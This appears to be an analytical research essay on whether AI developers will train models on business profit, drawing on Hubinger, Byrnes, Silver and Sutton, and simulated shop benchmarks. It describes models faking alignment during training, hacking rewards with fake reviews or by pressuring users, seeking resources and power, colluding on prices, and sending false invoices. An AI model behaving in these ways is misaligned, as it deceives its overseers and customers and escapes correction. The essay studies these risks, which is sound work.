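When SpaceX (2026) presented its second-quarter results on 4 August, its executives no longer mentioned Macrohard in their prepared remarks on AI. They talked about Grok, the coding company Cursor and computing power.

### What Musk's company released

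A week later SpaceXAI, as the AI business is now called, launched a product that does some of what Musk had promised. *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes agents that share a computer in the cloud and sign in to the applications their users already have. A sales bot updates customer records from call notes and drafts follow-up messages. An operations bot finds desks for new employees and processes invoices. An engineering bot reproduces a bug, files a report and passes the repair to another bot.

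Some SpaceXAI employees put a "chief of staff" bot in charge of several specialist bots, so it does a little management. But people assign the jobs, and the bots ask them for approvals and "judgment calls". Nearly all the examples are workplace tasks of the kind that environment companies already sell.

SpaceXAI also planned a more ambitious demonstration. Over three days in September, three of its employees were to found and build a company on camera, with Grok Bot as their only staff, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX AI team to build a company live* (2026). The programme was to include product decisions, sales, customer support and marketing.

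### Has anyone promised to train on profit?

On the August call, Musk said that his next model, Grok 5, due by the end of 2026, would learn from all the data SpaceX had produced in about 25 years, and that he expected this to make it "by far the best engineer". This would be training on a company's records, so it doesn't amount to a promise to train on the company's results. A model that learns to predict what SpaceX's engineers wrote is imitating them. To train on results, SpaceX would have to let the model make decisions and reward it according to how they turned out. The records could help with this, for example by providing designs whose test results are already known, but the reward would then be for good engineering and not for profit.

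Mechanize, the startup that sells coding tasks to AI developers, has the broadest aim, which is to automate all work. Taken literally, that includes management. Mechanize sells material for RL, so its aim is closer to a training plan than anything Altman or Musk has said. But a developer could pursue this aim by buying separate tasks for every occupation, each with its own grader, without ever using a company's profit as a reward. Mechanize's focus on software engineering is consistent with this piecemeal approach.

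The statements closest to a claim about reward are in technical documents and are much more modest. They include Anthropic's plan for new training in business skills and the Meta researchers' suggestions for rewarding other commercial results. David Silver, then at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton have proposed that agents learn from measured results in the real world.

| Statement or product | Do agents do most tasks? | Do agents manage? | Is the reward a company's results? |
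|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Organizations" level | Yes | Unclear | Not specified |
| Altman's AI chief executive | Not necessarily | Yes | Not specified |
| AIs running 85% of a division | Probably | Unclear | Not specified |
| Billion-dollar company of two or three people | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Macrohard | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| Grok Bot | Some | Only other bots | Not specified |
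| Mechanize's aim | Yes | Yes, if taken literally | Not specified |
| Anthropic's new business training | No claim | No claim | Possibly |
| Meta's suggestions | No claim | No claim | Yes, but narrow ones |

An AI chief executive could have an entirely human staff, so it wouldn't necessarily do most of the company's tasks. Luna, the AI that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, already has human employees.

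### How much are these statements worth?

An executive's ambition can lead a company to commit money and people. xAI made Macrohard one of its four areas and gave it its own leader, which was a bigger commitment than a post on X. But the project reportedly stalled as soon as that leader left.

Spending is harder to interpret, because a company can use its computers to train almost anything or rent them out. SpaceX made about $18.4 billion of capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, including roughly $15.8 billion in computing for AI. New rental agreements brought in $1.6 billion of its AI business's $2.6 billion in revenue that quarter. In November, International Business Times UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) reported that Musk had admitted SpaceX could not compete with its AI rivals, two of which, Anthropic and Google, were paying billions for its computing power.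 Such an admission is more believable than a promise because it makes the company's own models look worse.

Companies make promises partly for investors. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) argues that the share sale depended heavily on expected growth rather than the existing business. The sale later raised about $85.7 billion. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, accuses Musk of habitually making grand announcements around the time he raises money. Fundraising can't fully explain Musk's announcement of Macrohard, which came nine months before the filing, but it could explain why the prospectus featured the project so prominently two months after it had reportedly stopped.

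Statements that name a specific product and a near date have been more accurate. On the August call, Musk said that Grok 4.6 would probably come out the following week and Grok 4.7 in three or four weeks. Grok 4.6 came out that month, and by September Andon Labs had tested Grok 4.7 on its vending simulation. Outsiders can learn little about what a company is working on from a forecast like "someday", because it has no date to miss.

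Altman's more modest remarks in July could be self-serving too, so they aren't necessarily more reliable than his remarks in October. The Next Web points out that it suits him to call people irreplaceable when people blame tools like his for job cuts.

Altman's and Musk's ambitions are good evidence that developers want agents to do most office work, because the products and the market for training environments support the same conclusion. Their ambitions are weak evidence that an AI will soon manage a large company, and even weaker evidence about what developers will reward in training. They make training on profit a little more likely, since a developer that seriously wanted an AI manager would need a way to tell good management from bad, and profit is an obvious measure. But a developer could also use rubrics, or train on the separate skills that managers need.

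### The case for leaving people in charge

Altman argued in July that customers, employees and courts need someone to answer for what a company does, and that an AI can't be sued or dismissed in any way that matters to it. Cowen had made the related point that a chief executive's public role is becoming more important. SpaceXAI has built a similar division of labour into Grok Bot, where users set the goals and make the difficult decisions themselves.

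The evidence on ability supports this for now, since the models in Epoch AI's trial did worse on tasks that needed judgement. It is also easier to train models to do bounded work, because bounded work is easier to check than a company's strategy.

One objection is that the person held responsible may not be the one making the decisions. Altman suggested to Cowen that he might keep the public-facing part of his job while an AI worked out what OpenAI should do. OpenAI would then have a human chief executive answering for choices he hadn't made and perhaps couldn't explain.

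Supervision also tends to decrease over time. SpaceXAI's announcement describes a salesman who showed a bot a piece of work once and now will "fully trust it to run forever", without checking the results. A colleague in operations used to check her bots every 15 minutes but has stopped. SpaceXAI presents both as successes, and they may be, but each began as a limited task that a person supervised. If AIs become better managers than people, competition will also push companies to supervise them less.

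Keeping people in charge of companies also wouldn't stop developers from training AI models on commercial results. A developer could reward a sales bot for revenue even if a person had to approve every email. The bot would then learn to write emails that its supervisor approves and that persuade customers to buy, and some could be misleading in ways the supervisor doesn't notice.

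## How soon could open-ended profit become a training goal?

Researchers have already used RL to make a language model better at running a simulated shop. Training on the profit of real companies looks much further off. The main obstacle is that real customers take days or months to respond, however fast the model works.

### Silver and Sutton's rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), two of the best-known researchers in RL, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience instead of from human data. The agents' rewards would be measurable quantities in the world. The paper lists more than 20 examples, including profit, sales, income, exam results and energy consumption.

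"Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests that even one reward measured in the real world, such as profit, might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. A model rewarded only for a shop's profit would have to learn to bargain, keep accounts and deal with complaints.

But they also want people to be able to steer these agents, so they propose a reward that depends on what the user asks for. If the user types "improve my fitness", the software might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the combination. A shopkeeper's version could look like this:

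reward = profit in dollars + *w* × average review score

If the shopkeeper complained that customers were unhappy, the software would increase *w*.

The passage on profit and sales gives no date. It describes what developers could do, with profit as only one of many options, so it is weak evidence about what any company plans to train on.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but thinks the plan for steering it would fail, because a capable agent can find a harmful way to raise any of the proposed rewards. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's approval could pressure the user into approving.

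The shopkeeper's formula has the same weakness. Suppose *w* is 500 and an honest month brings $2,000 in profit and an average review of 4.0, for a reward of 4,000. Spending $200 on fake reviews might raise the average to 4.8, for a reward of 1,800 + 2,400 = 4,200. If the shopkeeper notices something is wrong and doubles *w*, the advantage of faking reviews grows from 200 to 600.

A developer could fix this by detecting fake reviews, much as Cursor changed its reward when its coding agent learned to avoid risky edits. Byrnes accepts that this cycle of training, spotting a problem and fixing it works today. He expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to hide problems from its developers. Until then, he thinks developers will get more impressive agents and higher profits. If he is right, the safety problem won't delay training on commercial results much, because the worst of it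 would appear only after the method had become profitable.

### Hubinger's argument

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) comes closer to a forecast about training. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, adapted the essay from a document he had written for colleagues. He wrote in November 2025 that there wasn't yet much training on long-term goals in the real world, but that the field was "very clearly moving in this direction". His example was Vending-Bench, which he noted was only a test. He wrote that training on a task like it would reward a model for acquiring resources and influence.

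He gave no date for the forecast, but part of it came true quickly. By May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed that it had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills, although it didn't say whether profit was the reward.

Hubinger's argument has four steps. First, developers can make a lot of money from models that pursue goals over long periods, such as an AI chief executive, and such goals reward gaining resources and power. Second, enough RL on these goals will turn a model into a consistent agent with long-term aims of its own. Third, most such agents would pretend to share their developers' values during training, to prevent their aims from being changed before release. Fourth, once a model is pretending, it earns high rewards whatever its aims are, so the rewards no longer correct them.

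In early 2024 he had put the chance of a catastrophe from this kind of training at 20 to 25%, higher than for either of the other two routes to misaligned goals he considered. In the 2025 essay he still called it the most concerning.

A model running a shop will usually end the year with more money if it spends the first month securing a cheap, exclusive supplier than if it starts selling at once. A sensible shopkeeper might do the same. The worry is that the model will learn that control over resources helps with any goal, and will seek that control in situations where nobody wants it to.

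This doesn't depend on the goal being profit. Byrnes points out that an agent told to help someone learn Spanish over five years could benefit from earning or stealing money to pay for tutors. Both arguments depend mostly on how long the agent has to plan and how freely it can act. A very long workplace task could therefore raise some of the same concerns as running a business, although running a business rewards acquiring money directly.

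### Is the selection strong enough?

One critic replied to Hubinger that most mathematically possible agents might fake good behaviour, but developers don't pick agents at random. They start with a model that has learned from human writing, then train it to be helpful and accept correction. The critic expects later training on long-term goals to make models somewhat more single-minded, but not enough to overcome the effects of this earlier training. Besides using rewards, developers can read a model's reasoning and use probes to look for signs of deception in its internal activity.

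Hubinger agreed that this describes current models and said it was the main hope for future ones. But he argued that starting with a decent model helps only if a decent model can also get high rewards. If the training goal can't be reached without seeking power, every model that scores well will seek power, including those that began with good values.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a high score requires dishonesty. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in the vending simulation in September without lying to anyone, which supports the critic by showing that a model can do very well there honestly. But Astra was being tested in the simulation, and a model trained on it repeatedly could still learn dishonest strategies that earn a little more. Nobody has published an experiment in which a leading model gets huge amounts of training on running a business, which is the case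 that worries Hubinger.

Byrnes's objection is also weaker for today's language models than for the agents Silver and Sutton have in mind. He thinks a language model's apparent kindness is mostly real, because the model learned its behaviour from people, and that an agent that learned almost everything from rewards would lack this protection. So the amount of profit training matters as well as whether it happens. Adding a few business simulations to a large mix of office tasks would be a much smaller step than Silver and Sutton's proposal.

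### Simulated shops for training

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) describes an environment in which a model runs a medium-sized online clothing shop. All three researchers work at AfterQuery, which supplies AI training data. The model uses the same 29 tools a human shopkeeper would have, on the kind of software real shops use. Simulated time passes according to how many actions the model takes, so a slow model isn't at a disadvantage.

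Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO on only five tasks. Its average score on other tasks in the same shop rose from 0.136 to 0.373. This is RL on running a business, though not on profit alone, because the score is a composite. They also tested the reward against a catalogue of known ways to cheat.

Other researchers have trained models to keep a business's costs down, which is one half of making a profit. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) uses the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. The paper describes a general-purpose language model as capable but volatile at this task, and tries to make it reliable using GRPO, with rewards based on comparing costs across a group of attempts.

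Developers could also adapt more ambitious simulations for training. In Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's *CEO-BENCH* (2026), a model runs a startup for 500 simulated days. It writes programs to query the company's databases, use its management tools and follow social media. The market keeps changing, and the model can see only part of it.

Developers have a commercial reason to train models this way, since an agent that reliably raised a shop's profit would be easy to sell. Business simulations should also need replacing less often than office tasks.

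A startup called E.env is trying to sell this advantage. It uses real financial data to build environments in which a model makes trading decisions and tries to develop profitable strategies. E.env argues that markets don't become too easy, because successful trading makes them more efficient and old strategies stop working. The company has backing from the startup investor Y Combinator but is still taking names for a waiting list, so its website isn't evidence of demand.

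Trading is also one of the easiest businesses to simulate. A developer can replay past prices, which a small trade would hardly have changed. A shop has no record of what its customers would have done if it had charged a dollar more.

AI models can also help build simulations. Zapier used models to generate its office tasks, and E.env generates its trading tasks with software. This should make it cheaper to simulate the suppliers, customers and competitors that a realistic business needs. But a buggy simulated customer might buy at any price, and a model trained on that customer would learn to overcharge. Developers already complain about careless AI-made copies of websites, and a mistake in a customer's behaviour would be harder to spot than a broken button.

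### What 128 real businesses would cost

Faisal reports that the real businesses in Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench ran for 77 hours with $1,000 each. Suppose a developer trained on businesses like these with a group of 128 attempts, the larger of the two sizes that Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned.

The group's 128 businesses would tie up $128,000, at $1,000 each. At 77 hours each, running them one after another would take 9,856 hours, or about 1.1 years. If they ran side by side, the developer would have one group of scores after 77 hours.

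Most of the $128,000 would come back. If each business lost $203, the average loss for Claude Fable 5.2 in the trial, the group would lose about $26,000. Computing might cost another $51,000, based on the $400 per agent that Bottleneck Labs paid for a similar length of time. One group would then cost about $77,000 in total.

A simulated year of vending costs between $104 and $810 in fees, depending on the model. The comparison for 128 attempts looks like this:

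| | Real 77-hour businesses | Simulated vending machines |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $128,000 | $64,000, all simulated |
| Business time covered | About 1.1 years | 128 years |
| Computing | About $51,000 | About $13,000 to $104,000 |
| Trading losses | About $26,000 | No real money |
| Time for one round | 77 hours | About 8 to 17 hours |

The last figure assumes that each of the 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a simulated year takes ten seconds. A developer running its own model would pay less than these fees, but its computing cost would fall in both columns. The real trial costs about $69,000 per year of business, roughly 85 to 660 times as much as the simulation.

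Even so, a large AI developer could afford it. A hundred rounds of training, with one group in each, would cost about $7.7 million, less than 1% of the billion dollars that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments. Time is a bigger problem. Each round has to use the latest version of the model, so the rounds have to run one after another. A hundred of them would take 321 days, during which a developer might release several new models.

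Longer trials would make this much worse. If each business ran for a year, the developer could update the model only once a year. At the same hourly rate, the computing for one round would cost more than $6 million.

Workplace tasks have less of this problem. A report that takes a person a week may take a model an hour, and faster computers will shorten that further. A real shop still has to wait for people to see an advertisement, receive the product and decide whether to come back.

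Instead of starting businesses, a developer could use records of what happened to existing ones. Meta did this with advertisements when it trained a grader on past clicks. A company that hosts thousands of online shops could, in principle, train a grader to predict which changes to a shop raise its profit. This would be much faster than starting businesses, but the model would be learning from predicted profit and could exploit the grader's mistakes.

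### Luck and delay

Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4 sales, according to Andon Labs. Luck alone could easily produce that spread, so the two businesses with four sales may not have had better ideas.

Suppose 128 businesses are all equally well run, and each can expect 2.2 sales, which is the average of those five. If customers arrive independently, the chance of making exactly *k* sales is:

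e^(−2.2) × 2.2^*k* ÷ *k*!

About 14 of the 128 businesses would sell nothing, and about 23 would make four or more sales. If sales were the reward, a business with no sales would get an advantage of −1.48 under the group-relative formula, and one with four sales would get +1.21. Training would reinforce whatever the lucky businesses happened to do, such as using a green logo.

Now suppose one advertisement raises expected sales by 20%, to 2.64. A business that uses it would sell more than a business that doesn't 49% of the time, tie 18% of the time and sell less 33% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, a researcher would need almost 200 businesses with each advertisement, or almost 400 in total. That is about three groups of 128 to learn about one of the hundreds of decisions each business makes.

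RL can work without establishing whether each decision was good. Over many rounds, luck tends to cancel out, while the benefit of better decisions adds up. Noise therefore makes training slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

Short trials also favour inaction. Even among Fable's own businesses in this trial, the one that sold nothing lost the least, $95.

A simulation can remove some of the luck. In StoreBench, a run plays out identically if the model takes the same actions. A developer could therefore return to one decision, change it and see what happens with the same customers and weather, which is impossible with a real shop. The developer would still have to vary the conditions between groups of runs, or the model might memorise the events of one year.

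Delay is harder to remove. *MerchantBench* (2026) simulates a shop for 365 days and lets the model act every 12 hours, or 730 times in all. The final result arrives only after the last orders have settled, and it has to serve as the score for everything the model did. If the model chose a bad supplier in March and lost customers in June, the score doesn't show whether the two are connected.

Rewarding each month's profit would provide feedback sooner but encourage short-term thinking. A developer could also train a second model to predict the final result from the current state of the business. The supply-chain paper avoids this method on the grounds that such predictions would probably be unreliable when feedback is late.

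### Simulation, law and misconduct

Success in a simulated business may not carry over to a real one. StoreBench reported improvement on new tasks, but in the same simulated shop. Fable 5.2 was much better at finding real customers than its poor vending results suggested. A model that detects a simulation may also behave differently outside it.

Agents trained in simulated markets can also learn to collude. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests trained agents for collusion by making one of them depart from its usual price or trade and watching how the others react. In one case, agents trained with Q-learning, an older RL method, played a pricing game, and their prices settled 73% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one agent cut its price, the others punished it enough to make the cut unprofitable.

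In a trading game, by contrast, Q-learning agents earned more than they would under full competition, even though an agent that deviated earned more and its rivals didn't punish it. The paper attributes this to a bias in how the agents learned. Only the first case resembles a working cartel, but a developer looking only at profits would have trouble telling the two apart. The paper applies the same test to language models trained with GRPO.

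In real markets, such behaviour would create legal problems. The developer would own or at least control the businesses, and might be liable for false advertising, unpaid taxes and price-fixing. RL also depends on failed attempts, which harm nobody in a simulation but could harm customers in real markets.

A hundred rounds of 128 attempts would mean 12,800 businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, one agent out of seven sent false invoices. At that rate, about 1,800 of the businesses would do the same. Seven agents are far too few for a reliable estimate. Stricter rules would also help, as they did in Andon Labs' trial, but even a rate of one in a thousand would mean about 13 fraudulent businesses.

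Other companies would probably intervene before a court did. Bottleneck Labs reports that Qwen 3.8 turned to invoices because email providers had blocked it for sending too many messages. A developer whose agents behaved like this could lose access to the email, advertising and payment services that it needs to continue the training.

Misconduct in simulations deters developers less. Anthropic dropped Opus 4.7's business training over dishonesty but began work on a replacement. Developers will probably respond to such problems by changing the reward, for example by subtracting points for lies and broken agreements. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned interest in environments with several goals at once, which would suit this approach.

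### Could models learn business without a profit reward?

Developers may never need to reward profit, because a business consists largely of smaller jobs, many of which they can grade separately. They could reward a model for getting a low price from a supplier, forecasting next month's demand, finding an error in the accounts or answering a complaint. The model would then combine these skills when asked to run a shop.

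Training on separate business tasks would be cheaper and safer than training on a whole year's profit. Each task gives quick feedback, and a rubric can penalise lying directly. One researcher told Barber and Denain that good tasks should build on common skills, so the business tasks would have to do the same. Models have also become much better at the vending simulation over the past year, and only one of them is publicly known to have had special training in business skills.

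It might not be enough. Models that score high on office work haven't reliably earned high balances in the vending simulation. Running a business also means deciding which job to do next and when to abandon a plan, and experts may not agree enough on these decisions to write a rubric. Where they don't, the eventual result may be the best training signal available.

Silver and Sutton's argument is also most persuasive here. A model graded by experts learns what they already know to look for, but a model rewarded for results could discover a strategy that none of them would have suggested, or a new kind of fraud.

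Developers will most likely teach most of the skills through bounded tasks, then use a smaller number of business simulations to teach models to combine them. StoreBench suggests that this second stage could be short, since five tasks were enough to nearly triple a small model's score. A short second stage would make Hubinger's argument less worrying, because that argument depends on large amounts of long-term training.

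### What varied training favours

A small share of business training could still matter because it makes the overall training more varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues on 3 December 2026, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in a model during RL. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

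For example, suppose a developer has enough computing for 10,000 updates. A habit that helps in only one environment gets about 1,000 updates if there are ten environments, but only about ten if there are 1,000. Reward-seeking can help in every environment, so it could benefit from all 10,000 updates in either case. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

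The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI found in July that later versions of o3 from a single training run sided more with their grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. The Olmo study was one person's project during a course, and the two models were trained differently, so its result limits how far the July finding applies but does not overturn it.

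If the prediction is right, moving training from maths and code to office work and then to simulated businesses would encourage reward-seeking, even if no single environment did. A reward-seeking model would run a simulated shop honestly when the grader checks for honesty, but might not when the grader scores only the bank balance.

### Longer tasks, simulated profit and real profit

Developers have already begun training on longer workplace tasks. Prime Intellect and Nvidia's long office workflows are one public example, and sellers report growing demand. The method doesn't have to change, because a long task can still end in a document or set of records that a grader can check. Tasks that would take a person several days will very likely be an ordinary part of training by the end of 2027. The main limits are the cost of long attempts and the difficulty of writing good tasks.

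The technical obstacles to training on simulated profit are small. The simulations exist, a group of attempts costs less than many companies spend on one employee, and researchers have shown that RL on a simulated shop works. There is perhaps an 80% chance that at least one leading developer will have trained a model on the profit of a simulated business by the end of 2027, and Anthropic may have already done so with Opus 4.7. The public might not find out, since developers rarely describe their training environments. Simulated profit is much less likely to become the main part of a model's training, because bounded tasks are easier to grade and cover more of what customers pay for.

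Training on real profit will probably take longer. Developers already train on clicks and on customers' responses to code, and they could extend this to sales or repeat orders within a year or two. They could also run a small experiment with real businesses for a few million dollars. But using the profit of whole companies as a major reward for a leading model would require thousands of businesses, slow rounds of training and legal responsibility for everything the model tried. The chance that a developer does this by the end of 2027 is probably below 5%.

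Trading could be an exception because results arrive quickly and there are no customers to mislead, although a model could still manipulate prices. The estimate should also rise if models trained in simulated shops start earning more in real ones. Developers would then have a reason to pay for real results, and could use a small amount of expensive real data to correct errors in the simulations.
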